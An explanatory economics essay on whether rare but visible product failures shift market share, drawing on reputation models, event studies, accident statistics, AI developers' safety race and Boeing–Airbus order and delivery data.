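# Do safety records decide market share when product failures are rare but highly visible?

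## What makes safety pay, and what makes speed pay?

Passenger jets, prescription drugs, driverless taxis and large business software systems seldom fail badly, but the press reports widely on the failures that do occur. Economists study how these failures affect the maker's sales as part of a broader question about what keeps sellers careful when buyers cannot see how careful they are. One answer is that buyers desert a maker whose product has hurt people, so the safer firms end up with the customers over the years. The competing answer is that buyers choose whichever product comes first or works best, and a failure leads only to a few weeks of weak sales and some legal costs.

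There is some evidence that both safety and performance help Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, win business customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, described safety as a persuasive selling point with businesses. Customers of the software firm Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. But Kahn also wrote that Claude was winning business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals", above all at writing code. Sales figures cannot separate the two effects when one product is ahead on both. Anthropic's executives also talk about safety alongside reliability, such as whether the model does what the customer asked, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

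A firm's safety record is the rate of harmful failures relative to how much people use its product. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, used accidents per departure. The main American carriers then had 15 to 25 accidents a year in more than five million flights, or at most about one per 200,000 flights. Rose counted accidents rather than deaths, judging that twenty accidents indicate a less safe system than one accident with the same total death toll. A visible failure is a single harmful event that the press reports widely and traces to a named product, and even a firm with an excellent safety record can have one. Market share is a firm's part of all sales, deliveries, rides or users in its market. The choice of measure can change the answer, because a manufacturer may miss a year's deliveries but keep every order.

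### Four ways a failure can cost a firm its share

After a visible failure, customers may leave or a regulator may stop sales. Courts and insurers may raise the firm's costs until it has to charge more or drop the product. The firm may also be unable to meet demand because it has slowed production to fix the fault.

A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, recounts Boeing's recent safety failures. The 737 Max had two fatal crashes within five months and was grounded for almost two years. Later, a door came off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, and the aviation regulator found scores of problems in factory audits. By then, Boeing's rival Airbus held nearly 62 percent of the market for narrow-body jets. It is unclear from that figure alone how many airlines wanted a safer aeroplane rather than one they could fly, or get,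 sooner.

Lost sales show that buyers choose on safety only if customers left because of safety concerns. A grounding stops sales even if every customer would have kept buying. Rose expects insurers to charge riskier firms more, and if a firm passes that cost on, customers may leave because of the higher price. Rose adds that pilots and cabin crew, who bear the most risk, may demand higher pay for it, which would also raise costs. A buyer who switches to a rival because the factory is two years behind is choosing on delivery time. The cleanest test is a product that stayed legal, kept its price and remained available after the failure. Such cases are scarce because a failure large enough to frighten buyers usually leads to regulatory action and lawsuits as well.

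It is also hard to tell why customers stay after a failure. They may care a good deal about safety but have no other supplier, or they may reasonably conclude that one failure is little help in predicting the next, as with all rare events.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

The standard argument that buyers can discipline a seller on their own comes from *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981). Its model assumes that there are no courts or regulators and that managers want only money. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but if a seller cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and never buy from that seller again.

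A seller that promises high quality and delivers low quality saves the difference in cost immediately, but loses the profit on all sales from the next period on. It cheats if the saving is larger than the lost profit. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, there is no future profit to lose, so the seller always cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for a promise of quality. Cheating can therefore be worthwhile even if every customer learns of it. To prevent it, the price must be far enough above cost that the present value of future profit exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

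In the model, new firms enter and compete that margin away. They cannot do this by cutting prices, since buyers read a low price as a sign of low quality, so they spend on things that would lose their value if the firm lost its reputation, such as advertising or expensive shop fittings. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats.

Carl Shapiro turned the idea into a formula, first in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and then in print in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Write p for the price, c for the cost of making the good product, c₀ for the cost of making the worst product the law allows, and r for the interest rate over one period. A firm that cuts quality and then leaves the market earns p − c₀, once. A firm that keeps quality up forever earns p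 − c every period, with a present value of (1 + r)/r times p − c. Keeping quality up pays as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first. Free entry holds the price to the lowest level at which that is true:

p = c + r(c − c₀)

If the good product costs $100 to make, the bad one costs $80, and the interest rate is 5 percent, the firm needs a premium of only $1, for a price of $101, to stay honest.

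That result depends on buyers noticing a cut in quality straight away. Shapiro also analyzed the case where they may miss it, and gave safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers have only a probability d of noticing in each period, r/d replaces r in the formula. With a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the premium in the example rises from $1 to $10. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it rises to $100, and the product has to sell for twice what it costs to make. Reputation can therefore protect the taste of a hamburger, Klein and Leffler's own example, with a small premium, but protecting a hidden safety margin takes a large one. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium by limiting what a firm can gain from cutting quality. If the law raised the cost of making the worst permitted product from $80 to $95, the $100 premium would fall to $25.

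A third model, in Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), connects reputation directly to market share. In it, better firms have more customers because fewer dissatisfied ones leave and word of mouth brings in others. This effect is weak when failures are rare, since nearly all of the less safe firm's customers are satisfied too.

For products of this kind the argument comes down to one line. A firm keeps its safety spending if

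saving from the cut < added chance of a visible failure × future profit lost in that failure

A hypothetical firm could save $100 million a year by dropping a testing programme, but this would add one percentage point to its yearly chance of a visible failure. Dropping the programme pays unless a failure would cost the firm more than $10 billion ($100 million divided by 0.01).

If the firm earns $2 billion a year and discounts the future at 8 percent, its entire stream of profit is worth $25 billion. To deter the firm from dropping the tests, a failure would have to permanently destroy 40 percent of that, or $10 billion. If every customer left but came back after three years, the loss would be about $5.2 billion, and dropping the tests would still pay. Deterrence therefore depends as much on how long buyers remember a failure as on how angry they are at first.

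The $10 billion covers every cost to the firm. If fines, damages and repairs came to $6 billion, lost business would have to make up only the other $4 billion. Economists call that part the reputational penalty, meaning the business a firm loses because buyers trust it less. So a firm may be very careful even in an industry where customers hardly react, because courts and regulators provide most of the deterrent.

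Even when buyers react to failures, a firm may cut safety if it underestimates its risks or doesn't expect to stay in business. If its managers believe that the cut adds a tenth of a percentage point rather than a full one, they will calculate a threshold of $100 billion and go ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered this kind of overconfidence a real danger with neural networks, whose failures are hard to predict. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can keep a firm honest if everyone knows the date of its last sale, while a firm whose sales are growing needs a smaller premium because it has more to lose. A company close to bankruptcy resembles a firm near its last sale, since its shareholders keep the gains from a gamble on safety and limited liability caps their losses. Rose, who made this argument about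 airlines, also doubted it because failing airlines tend to end in mergers, and an accident lowers what a buyer will pay. Rose's data on 31 carriers from 1955 to 1983 gave only weak evidence that profitability affected safety.

### What speed adds to the sum

The only reward for cutting safety considered so far is the money saved. But testing also takes time, so a firm that skips it may reach the market before its rivals and earn extra sales, which are its lead-time advantage. Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, listed possible sources of this advantage: patents or secrets that keep the product ahead, early access to scarce hardware, data and staff, and the switching costs of existing customers. Switching costs are the money, time or retraining a customer needs to change supplier. Airlines have large ones, in part because an airline with a single type of jet saves on training.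 The Cato Institute article gives these costs as a reason to expect little movement between Boeing and Airbus in the short run.

Suppose that skipping the tests saves the invented firm the same $100 million and also brings the launch forward, giving it a lead worth another $300 million a year. The gain from skipping them is now $400 million, and a failure would have to cost $40 billion to deter the firm. But the whole business is worth $25 billion, and the owners can't lose more than that, so the threat of losing customers no longer deters them. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a firm may give catastrophes too little weight because it can't lose more than it is able to pay.

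Switching costs reduce what a firm loses when its product fails. Suppose a failure would cost the firm $15 billion if customers could leave freely, well above the $10 billion that deters a safety cut when there is no lead to win. If retraining and contracts hold half of those customers in place, the loss drops to $7.5 billion and the cut pays. Switching costs also make an early lead more valuable, because the customers a firm wins first tend to stay. These effects are partly offset because customers who do leave are unlikely to pay the switching costs again to come back, and a careful buyer who expects to be tied to a supplier for ten years has reason to ask more questions before signing.

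Then there are rivals who do not wait. Give the invented firm one competitor of the same size, keep the cost of a failure at $15 billion, and let a firm that launches first take $300 million of the other's yearly profit. Skipping the tests saves $100 million and adds $150 million in expected failure costs, so a firm with no competitor would run them. With the competitor, the firm's expected yearly profit looks like this:

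| | Rival runs the tests | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm runs the tests | $2,000 million | $1,700 million |
| Firm skips them | $2,250 million | $1,950 million |

The firm earns more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip. Neither gains a lead, each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had tested, and the products they sell are riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. It can happen even when managers aren't careless. Both firms would prefer the outcome in the top left corner of the table, where both test, but neither can reach it by acting alone.

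Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they do not sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together make drug makers bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They also concede that a lead may be worth little. A firm that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow, and some economists hold that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If waiting were worth $50 million a year to the hypothetical firm, a failure costing just over $5 billion would be enough to make it keep the tests. Askell and colleagues deliberately assume the pessimistic case, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

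Evidence on which case fits AI is mixed. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if the company sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company", and reports his complaint that safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear. An executive's fear is decent evidence of what executives believe, which is enough to start a race, but poor evidence of how large the lead-time advantage is. Customers' behaviour points to a smaller advantage. Kahn found business buyers using several AI models side by side: the design firm Figma chose Claude for one product and kept OpenAI and Google models for others, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some features of its office software to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Buyers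 who can change supplier that easily make a lead less durable, and they can also leave after a failure.

### Reading the cost of a failure from share prices

All of these calculations depend on how much a firm loses in a failure, which researchers often estimate from share prices using event studies. According to MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the method is popular because share prices reflect the effect of an event at once if investors are rational, while direct measures can take months or years.

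The researcher first chooses the event and a short window around it, often the day of the news and the day after. The researcher then uses a longer period before the window, such as 120 trading days, to estimate how the stock normally moves with the market, and predicts from this what the stock would have returned without the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

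Suppose the invented firm's shares normally move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day of a failure, the market falls 1 percent, so the firm's shares should fall 1.2 percent. They fall 7.2 percent. The abnormal return is minus 6 percent, or a loss of $1.5 billion for a company worth $25 billion. If investors expect $600 million in fines and damages and $400 million in repairs, the remaining $500 million is an estimate of the reputational penalty. Even the full $1.5 billion is far less than the $10 billion that would have made the tests worth keeping.

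A single case like this one is noisy evidence. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, calculated that the daily returns of the average American listed share between 1990 and 2002 had a standard deviation of 5.3 percent, so an abnormal fall of 6 percent in such a share is not very unusual. For the least volatile tenth of shares, the figure was 1.4 percent, and the same fall would be very rare. Averaging over many firms helps a great deal if the date is exact. Kothari and Warner estimate that six average shares are enough to detect a 10 percent effect that arrives on one known day, but if the effect is spread over six months, 200 shares detect it only 65 percent of the time. Claims about a failure's effect on a company's value over the following year therefore deserve much less trust than claims about its effect over the following day.

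Splitting the loss into fines and reputational damage requires a further guess about the fines investors expect. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) mostly avoids that problem by studying British financial firms, where the regulator makes one public announcement that states the full penalty. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. They followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties. In a 2011 version of the paper, fines for harming third parties even had a weakly positive effect on share prices. Financial misconduct is different from a crash, but the pattern fits the reputation argument, in which only people who deal with a seller can punish it, so a pedestrian injured by a faulty car cannot punish the carmaker by taking their business elsewhere.

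Even a precise event study measures a firm's value, not its market share. A share price reflects everything investors expect to affect profit, so it may fall entirely because of fines and repairs while every customer stays. The price is a forecast that investors may get wrong, and it moves only when they learn something they had not expected. Profit can also fall without any loss of market share, as it would if the invented firm kept all its customers after the failure by giving them a discount. If a crash puts people off flying altogether, every aircraft maker can lose value while each keeps the same share of a smaller market.

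## Can buyers tell which producer is safer?

Buyers can move their business to the safer firm only if they know which firm that is. They can compare the firms' accident records, but when accidents are rare, luck has a large influence on those records. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the worldwide rate for 2021 to 2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At rates like that, an aircraft maker can be considerably less safe than its rival and still go years without a fatal accident.

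### How much luck there is in a short record

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of accidents, provided that accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a maker's jets have m accidents on average over a given number of flights, the chance of exactly k accidents is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

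Take two makers whose jets each fly 10 million flights. The riskier maker has a true rate of one fatal accident per 5 million flights, and the safer maker one per 10 million. They should therefore expect two accidents and one. The formula gives these chances:

| Fatal accidents in 10 million flights | Safer maker | Riskier maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
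| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

The safer maker has more accidents than the riskier one about 18 percent of the time. This includes a chance of about 9 percent that it has at least one while the riskier maker has none, and about 7 percent that it has at least two while the riskier maker has one. The two makers tie about 21 percent of the time. A buyer who picks the maker with fewer accidents is therefore right about 61 percent of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss would raise that to 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for a buyer who ignores the record.

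Safety records become more reliable as flights accumulate, but slowly. With 100 million flights each, the safer maker would have the better record about 96 percent of the time. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 33.1 million jet departures worldwide in 2025, so the two makers would need about six years of the entire world's traffic at that rate to reach a combined 200 million flights.

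Rival jets may also be much closer in safety than the two in the example. According to Boeing, the older generation of the Airbus A320 family has had 14 accidents that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone, or 0.07 per million departures. The competing Boeing 737-600 to 737-900 series has had 11, or 0.08 per million. Chance could easily account for a gap that small. The newer Airbus A350 has a rate of 0.46, more than six times the A320's, but this comes from a single accident, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.6. The Boeing 787 has a rate of zero because Boeing's summary leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 people on board a 787. The crash was left out because an international panel still classed its cause as unknown.

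### What a clean record proves

If each use of a product has a chance p of failing, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians usually consider a value of p implausibly high if it gives such a run less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n uses with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

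In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out only a risk above 1 in 100. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, although it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

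For an aircraft maker, 10 million flights without a fatal accident rule out only rates above one per 3.3 million. Both makers in the example are safer than that, so a clean record would not distinguish them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule is also awkward for comparisons. If one maker has 10 million clean flights and a newcomer has one million, the newcomer's upper bound is ten times higher because its jets have flown less.

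Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for n gives

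n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years without a death, or about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of US drivers. If one death occurred, they would need to drive about 435 million miles in total.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a death rate 20 percent lower than the human one. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized estimates of this kind for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism does not apply to the 275 million figure, which was calculated without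 the normal distribution, and it matters little for the 11 billion figure, because a fleet driving that far would have about 100 deaths. A customer comparing two driverless firms would need data from even more miles, because both death rates would be uncertain.

### When one failure is enough

So far this section has considered only whether an accident happened, but investigators often also find out why, and the cause can matter much more than the number of accidents. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, describe how American courts separate manufacturing defects, which are random flaws in single units, from design defects, which make every unit in the product line suspect. A badly fitted part may affect only one jet, whereas a fault in the flight-control software, as in the 737 Max crashes, is present in every jet of the type.

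Suppose buyers think there is a 1 percent chance that a new jet has a hidden design fault, and that the fault would raise its rate of fatal accidents from one per 10 million flights to one per 500,000. The jet then has one fatal accident in its first 500,000 flights. The chance of that record is 37 percent if the design is faulty and about 5 percent if it is sound, so buyers should raise their estimate from 1 percent to about 7 percent. Two accidents in the same number of flights should raise it to 61 percent. If investigators find the fault, buyers can be nearly certain of it after one accident.

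When buyers learn that a firm has hidden failures, they have to doubt its whole record, even for products with no known failures, because the firm kept the failure count they relied on artificially low. A concealed fault that hurt nobody can therefore be stronger evidence against a firm than a fatal crash that was not its fault.

### Can informed buyers police the seller?

The economists Polinsky and Shavell were interested in buyers' reactions because they doubted the value of product liability, the rules that let injured customers sue a manufacturer. They argued that lost sales and regulation already keep many widely sold products fairly safe, so lawsuits over those products add little safety. They also argued that lawsuits cost more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

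Polinsky and Shavell cited several cases as evidence of buyers' power. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American car sales fell 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Volvo could charge extra because of its reputation for safety. Polinsky and Shavell expected buyers to be best informed about popular products, since the press and regulators have more reason to investigate a best-selling drug than a space heater from a small local manufacturer. They conceded that buyers often miss harms that are infrequent, hard to trace, delayed or concealed.

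Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, dismissed the cases as anecdotes. They also thought buyers learn about dangers too late. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. They doubted that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits, because a lawsuit can uncover problems that reporters and regulators then pursue. They cited interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms rated liability as a bigger influence on design than regulation or reputation, although the executives were often unsure what the law required them to change.

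*A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) is a reply to criticism from Goldberg and Zipursky. Polinsky and Shavell said their critics were attacking a proposal they had never made, to end liability for all widely sold products. They noted that Goldberg and Zipursky had not disputed the facts of the cases, and added that a public database of product incidents, which the American government was then building, would lead buyers to penalize unsafe producers more.

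The arithmetic supports Polinsky and Shavell for products that are widely used and fail fairly often. If a product injures one person per million uses and is used a billion times, it will injure about 1,000 people, while an equally used rival that is half as dangerous will injure about 500. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, provided that somebody collects the reports. But wide use does not always produce enough failures to compare. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, yet a popular jet has only about a dozen fatal accidents over its entire history.

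Buyers reacted strongly in the Tylenol and Audi cases, but these cases are poor evidence that buyers can tell which producer is safer. Audi lost customers even though a government study later blamed the drivers. Someone had tampered with the Tylenol, as Goldberg and Zipursky point out, so the deaths revealed little about how carefully the company made it.

Buyers who read too much into a single accident can still make firms more careful, because firms may fear losing them. If buyers desert any maker that has a fatal accident, the riskier maker in the earlier example has an 86 percent chance of losing them, and the safer maker, with half the accident rate, has a 63 percent chance. The safer maker will probably lose its customers too, but the lower risk still gives it a reason to prevent accidents. If buyers understood how little one accident proves about a maker's safety, they would punish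 it less, and the firm would have less reason to prevent it. Polinsky and Shavell can therefore be right that lost sales encourage care, even in industries where the safer firm does not gain market share.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right about delay when failures are very rare. The Firestone tyres are a different case. Several hundred deaths are plenty to count, so the delay more likely came from the difficulty of connecting them to the tyres. Lawsuits are useful in both situations. A lawsuit that uncovers a design fault or a cover-up turns a single accident from weak evidence into strong evidence, and buyers of a product that rarely fails have few other ways to get strong evidence.

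### What can replace the count

When a product has not failed yet, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with everything else known about the risk, instead of using the most cautious bound.

Buyers could compare milder events, which are more common. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 110.2 airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, of which 11.8 were fatal. If the two makers' accidents followed the same ratio, their expected totals would be about 19 and 9, compared with two and one fatal accidents, and the safer maker would have fewer accidents about 95 percent of the time. For driverless cars, comparing injuries instead of deaths reduces Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles to 161 million, which a commercial fleet such as Waymo's can cover.

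Buyers can use mild events to judge which producer is safer only if those events have the same causes as the deadly ones. IATA's most common accidents in 2025 included tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway, and damage on the ground. Loss of control in flight, a leading cause of deaths, did not occur that year. Boeing's list for 2025 includes a parked jet hit by a ground vehicle in Munich and a jet that flew into swans near London, neither of which reflects much on the manufacturer.

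Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, are even more common, and investigators can learn from them before anyone is hurt. But outsiders usually depend on the firm to report them, so a candid firm can look more dangerous than a secretive one. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) describes a study in which Cornell University researchers interviewed 12 employees of driverless-car companies. The employees saw safety data as a competitive advantage, partly because a firm can use crash data to train its cars to avoid the same mistake. American and European rules require companies to report little more than the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was injured. The researchers suggested that companies turn difficult situations into shared tests for every firm's cars, which would let other firms learn from them without seeing the raw video.

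Audits check how a firm works, so buyers don't have to wait for failures to judge its safety. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. Those rates imply about 30 accidents among the audited airlines and 21 among the rest, which made only about a fifth of the flights, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The audit itself may not have made the first group safer, since well-run airlines are more likely to seek and pass one. Passengers can use the result to choose an airline either way, but a regulator deciding whether to require audits needs to know whether they improve safety.

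Certification is less useful for choosing between firms. When a regulator approves two jets, it confirms that both meet the minimum standard, but buyers cannot tell from the certificates which jet is safer. New technology may not even have a minimum standard. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) called American vehicle standards a common but imperfect floor for conventional cars, and noted that they did not address automated driving systems.

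Professional buyers can check more for themselves. An airline ordering a hundred jets can afford engineers to examine the design and the maintenance data, and its order is large enough for the manufacturer to answer their questions. Insurers see claims from many customers, including small ones that never reach the news. They can also pay for tests that no single buyer would fund, as American car insurers do through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Polinsky and Shavell list the institute's crash-test ratings among the sources open to consumers. These tests measure how well a car protects its occupants before any customer has an accident. For very rare disasters, however, insurers have the same few events to learn from as everyone else, and their prices depend heavily on judgement.

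### Why AI models are harder still

An aircraft type may fly for decades, while AI developers replace their models often. Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months and customers use each one 100 million times. After a year, the developer's models have been used 300 million times, but at most 100 million of those uses involved the model it is now selling. If that model has caused no serious harm, the rule of three rules out only rates above about one in 33 million. The earlier models' records help only if the new one behaves the same way, which is what a buyer wants to know. Kalra and Paddock described the same problem for driverless cars, where verifying each improvement would take many millions of new miles of driving.

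The Poisson assumptions are also doubtful for AI. Someone who finds a way to make a model do harm can publish the method, and hundreds of similar failures may follow within days. Outsiders often cannot turn these failures into a rate, because the developer holds the figures on total use. But every customer of a given model uses essentially the same product, so a failure that others can reproduce resembles a design fault more than a defect in one unit. A single example can therefore be informative until the developer changes the model.

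Business customers can also test a model before they buy it, far more cheaply than an airline could test a jet. These tests are good at finding common failures, but a customer who runs 10,000 randomly chosen tests has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million uses.

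## Did crashes cost aircraft makers their customers?

Airlines can judge a jet's safety better than most buyers can judge most products, so aircraft makers are a good test of whether failures drive customers away. An early case is the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engined wide-body jet that entered service in 1971. The following year, a cargo door blew off one over Ontario, but the crew landed safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then let McDonnell Douglas handle the repairs through voluntary notices to airlines. In 1974 a door failed in the same way on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. In May 1979 an engine tore loose from an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, and the FAA grounded the type for about five weeks. Investigators blamed a shortcut that the airline's mechanics had used to remove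 engines, but they also criticized the design for being easy to damage.

The economist Andrew Chalk concluded in a 1986 paper on the DC-10 that McDonnell Douglas's shares had lost more than regulation and lawsuits could explain, apparently because investors also expected the company to lose business. But Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso, in *After the Crash* (1983), found little sign that travellers avoided the DC-10 once it was flying again. Both findings can be true because McDonnell Douglas sold to airlines, and an airline choosing a jet for the next twenty years may be warier than someone booking a single flight.

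The DC-10's sales don't show clearly whether crashes drove customers away. McDonnell Douglas built 446, including 60 tankers for the US Air Force. Lockheed built only 250 of the DC-10's closest rival, the L-1011 TriStar, and then stopped making airliners. The TriStar never had a comparable design scandal, but it entered service about eight months after the DC-10 because its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt. Airlines ordered few DC-10s after 1979, but a recession and newer twin-engined jets would have hurt sales anyway.

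### What a crash costs the manufacturer

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, extended the analysis to other fatal crashes that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure. The manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in share value. Chalk used share prices to try to separate the effects of regulation, lawsuits and the market, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits did not account for the whole loss, so some of it was a reputational penalty.

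The $21.3 million penalty was small, less than the price of one new wide-body jet. A safety measure that lowered the chance of such a crash by one percentage point would have saved shareholders about $213,000 on average. But the full cost may be higher if investors had already allowed for some risk of a crash.

Later studies with larger samples also found small average effects. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) summarizes several of them. Walker and colleagues (2005) studied 138 accidents involving American airlines between 1962 and 2003. Within a trading day of the news, the airlines' shares fell 2.8 percent on average and the aircraft makers' shares fell 0.8 percent. Krieger and Chen (2015) found that manufacturers' shares quickly fell by about half a percent. The shares kept falling for weeks if the manufacturer might have been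 at fault, but recovered if it was not.

The average is small partly because it mixes these two kinds of crash. Many crashes result from weather, crew mistakes or poor maintenance, and give an airline no reason to avoid the manufacturer. *Market forces and aircraft safety*, an event study of three deadly crashes and the three American makers of airliners, also found that the effects depended on the main cause of each crash. Investors therefore seem to distinguish design faults from other causes, at least once investigators have given them some evidence of the cause.

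### How the 737 Max failed

Boeing developed the 737 Max in response to the Airbus A320neo family, launched in 2010 with new engines that saved fuel. Boeing had expected airlines to wait for an all-new jet, but Southwest Airlines, which flew only 737s, threatened to switch to Airbus. In 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

The larger engines sat further forward and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, so a single faulty reading could force the jet into a dive. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the Max without simulator training, and a congressional investigation found that it had promised Southwest $1 million per jet if its pilots needed that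 training. Switching costs had kept Southwest loyal to the 737, and they also gave Boeing a reason to play down how much the plane had changed.

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Max crashed and killed 157. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

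The months between the crashes are the closest thing to a clean test of how buyers react, because airlines could still legally buy and fly the Max. Lion Air threatened to cancel its orders, but no wave of cancellations followed. Aviation Today (2019) reported that Boeing finished 2018 with 893 net orders, ahead of Airbus's 747. These orders don't show that airlines ignored a known fault, because Boeing was still defending the design and suggesting that Lion Air's maintenance and pilots were to blame, an explanation that became much harder to believe after the second crash.

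Boeing's next visible failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Max 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the jet had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar jets for about three weeks and capped 737 production at 38 a month until Boeing's quality improved.

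### What happened to orders and deliveries

Net orders are new orders minus cancellations and changes to existing orders. They are the better measure of what airlines wanted, while deliveries also depend on what factories could build and regulators would allow. These are the makers' own totals, except that Airbus's order figure for 2026 is gross, before cancellations:

| Year | Boeing net orders | Airbus net orders | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of deliveries |
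|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 893 | 747 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | −87 | 768 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | −471 | 268 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2021 | 479 | 507 | 340 | 611 | 36% |
| 2022 | 774 | 820 | 480 | 661 | 42% |
| 2023 | 1,314 | 2,094 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 377 | 826 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 1,173 | 889 | 600 | 793 | 43% |
| 2026, to October | 783 | 1,376 (gross) | 524 | 621 | 46% |

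Boeing's order totals differ between publications because the company also publishes a version adjusted for orders that do not meet accounting rules (Boeing, 2026). The adjusted total for 2020 is −1,026. The 1,173 for 2025 probably includes a similar adjustment, but upwards, since Boeing had only 908 net orders at the end of that November, according to ARY News' *Boeing deliveries fall 17% in November, trail Airbus*.

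The order figures for 2026 combine monthly reports. For Boeing, Orient Aviation's *Boeing reports 161 deliveries for three months to September 30* (2026) gives 618 net orders for the first nine months, and Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026) adds 165 in October, with no cancellations. For Airbus, CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026) gives 1,174 gross orders for the first nine months, and APA's *Airbus vor hektischem Endspurt* (2026) adds 202 orders in October. Boeing's gross total for the same ten months was 828, so Airbus was well ahead on gross orders.

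### Why Boeing delivered fewer jets

Airbus's share of deliveries rose from 50 percent in 2018 to 57 percent in 2025 because Boeing delivered about 200 fewer jets. Airbus itself delivered seven fewer. It could not have supplied many airlines with jets any sooner, whatever they thought of Boeing.

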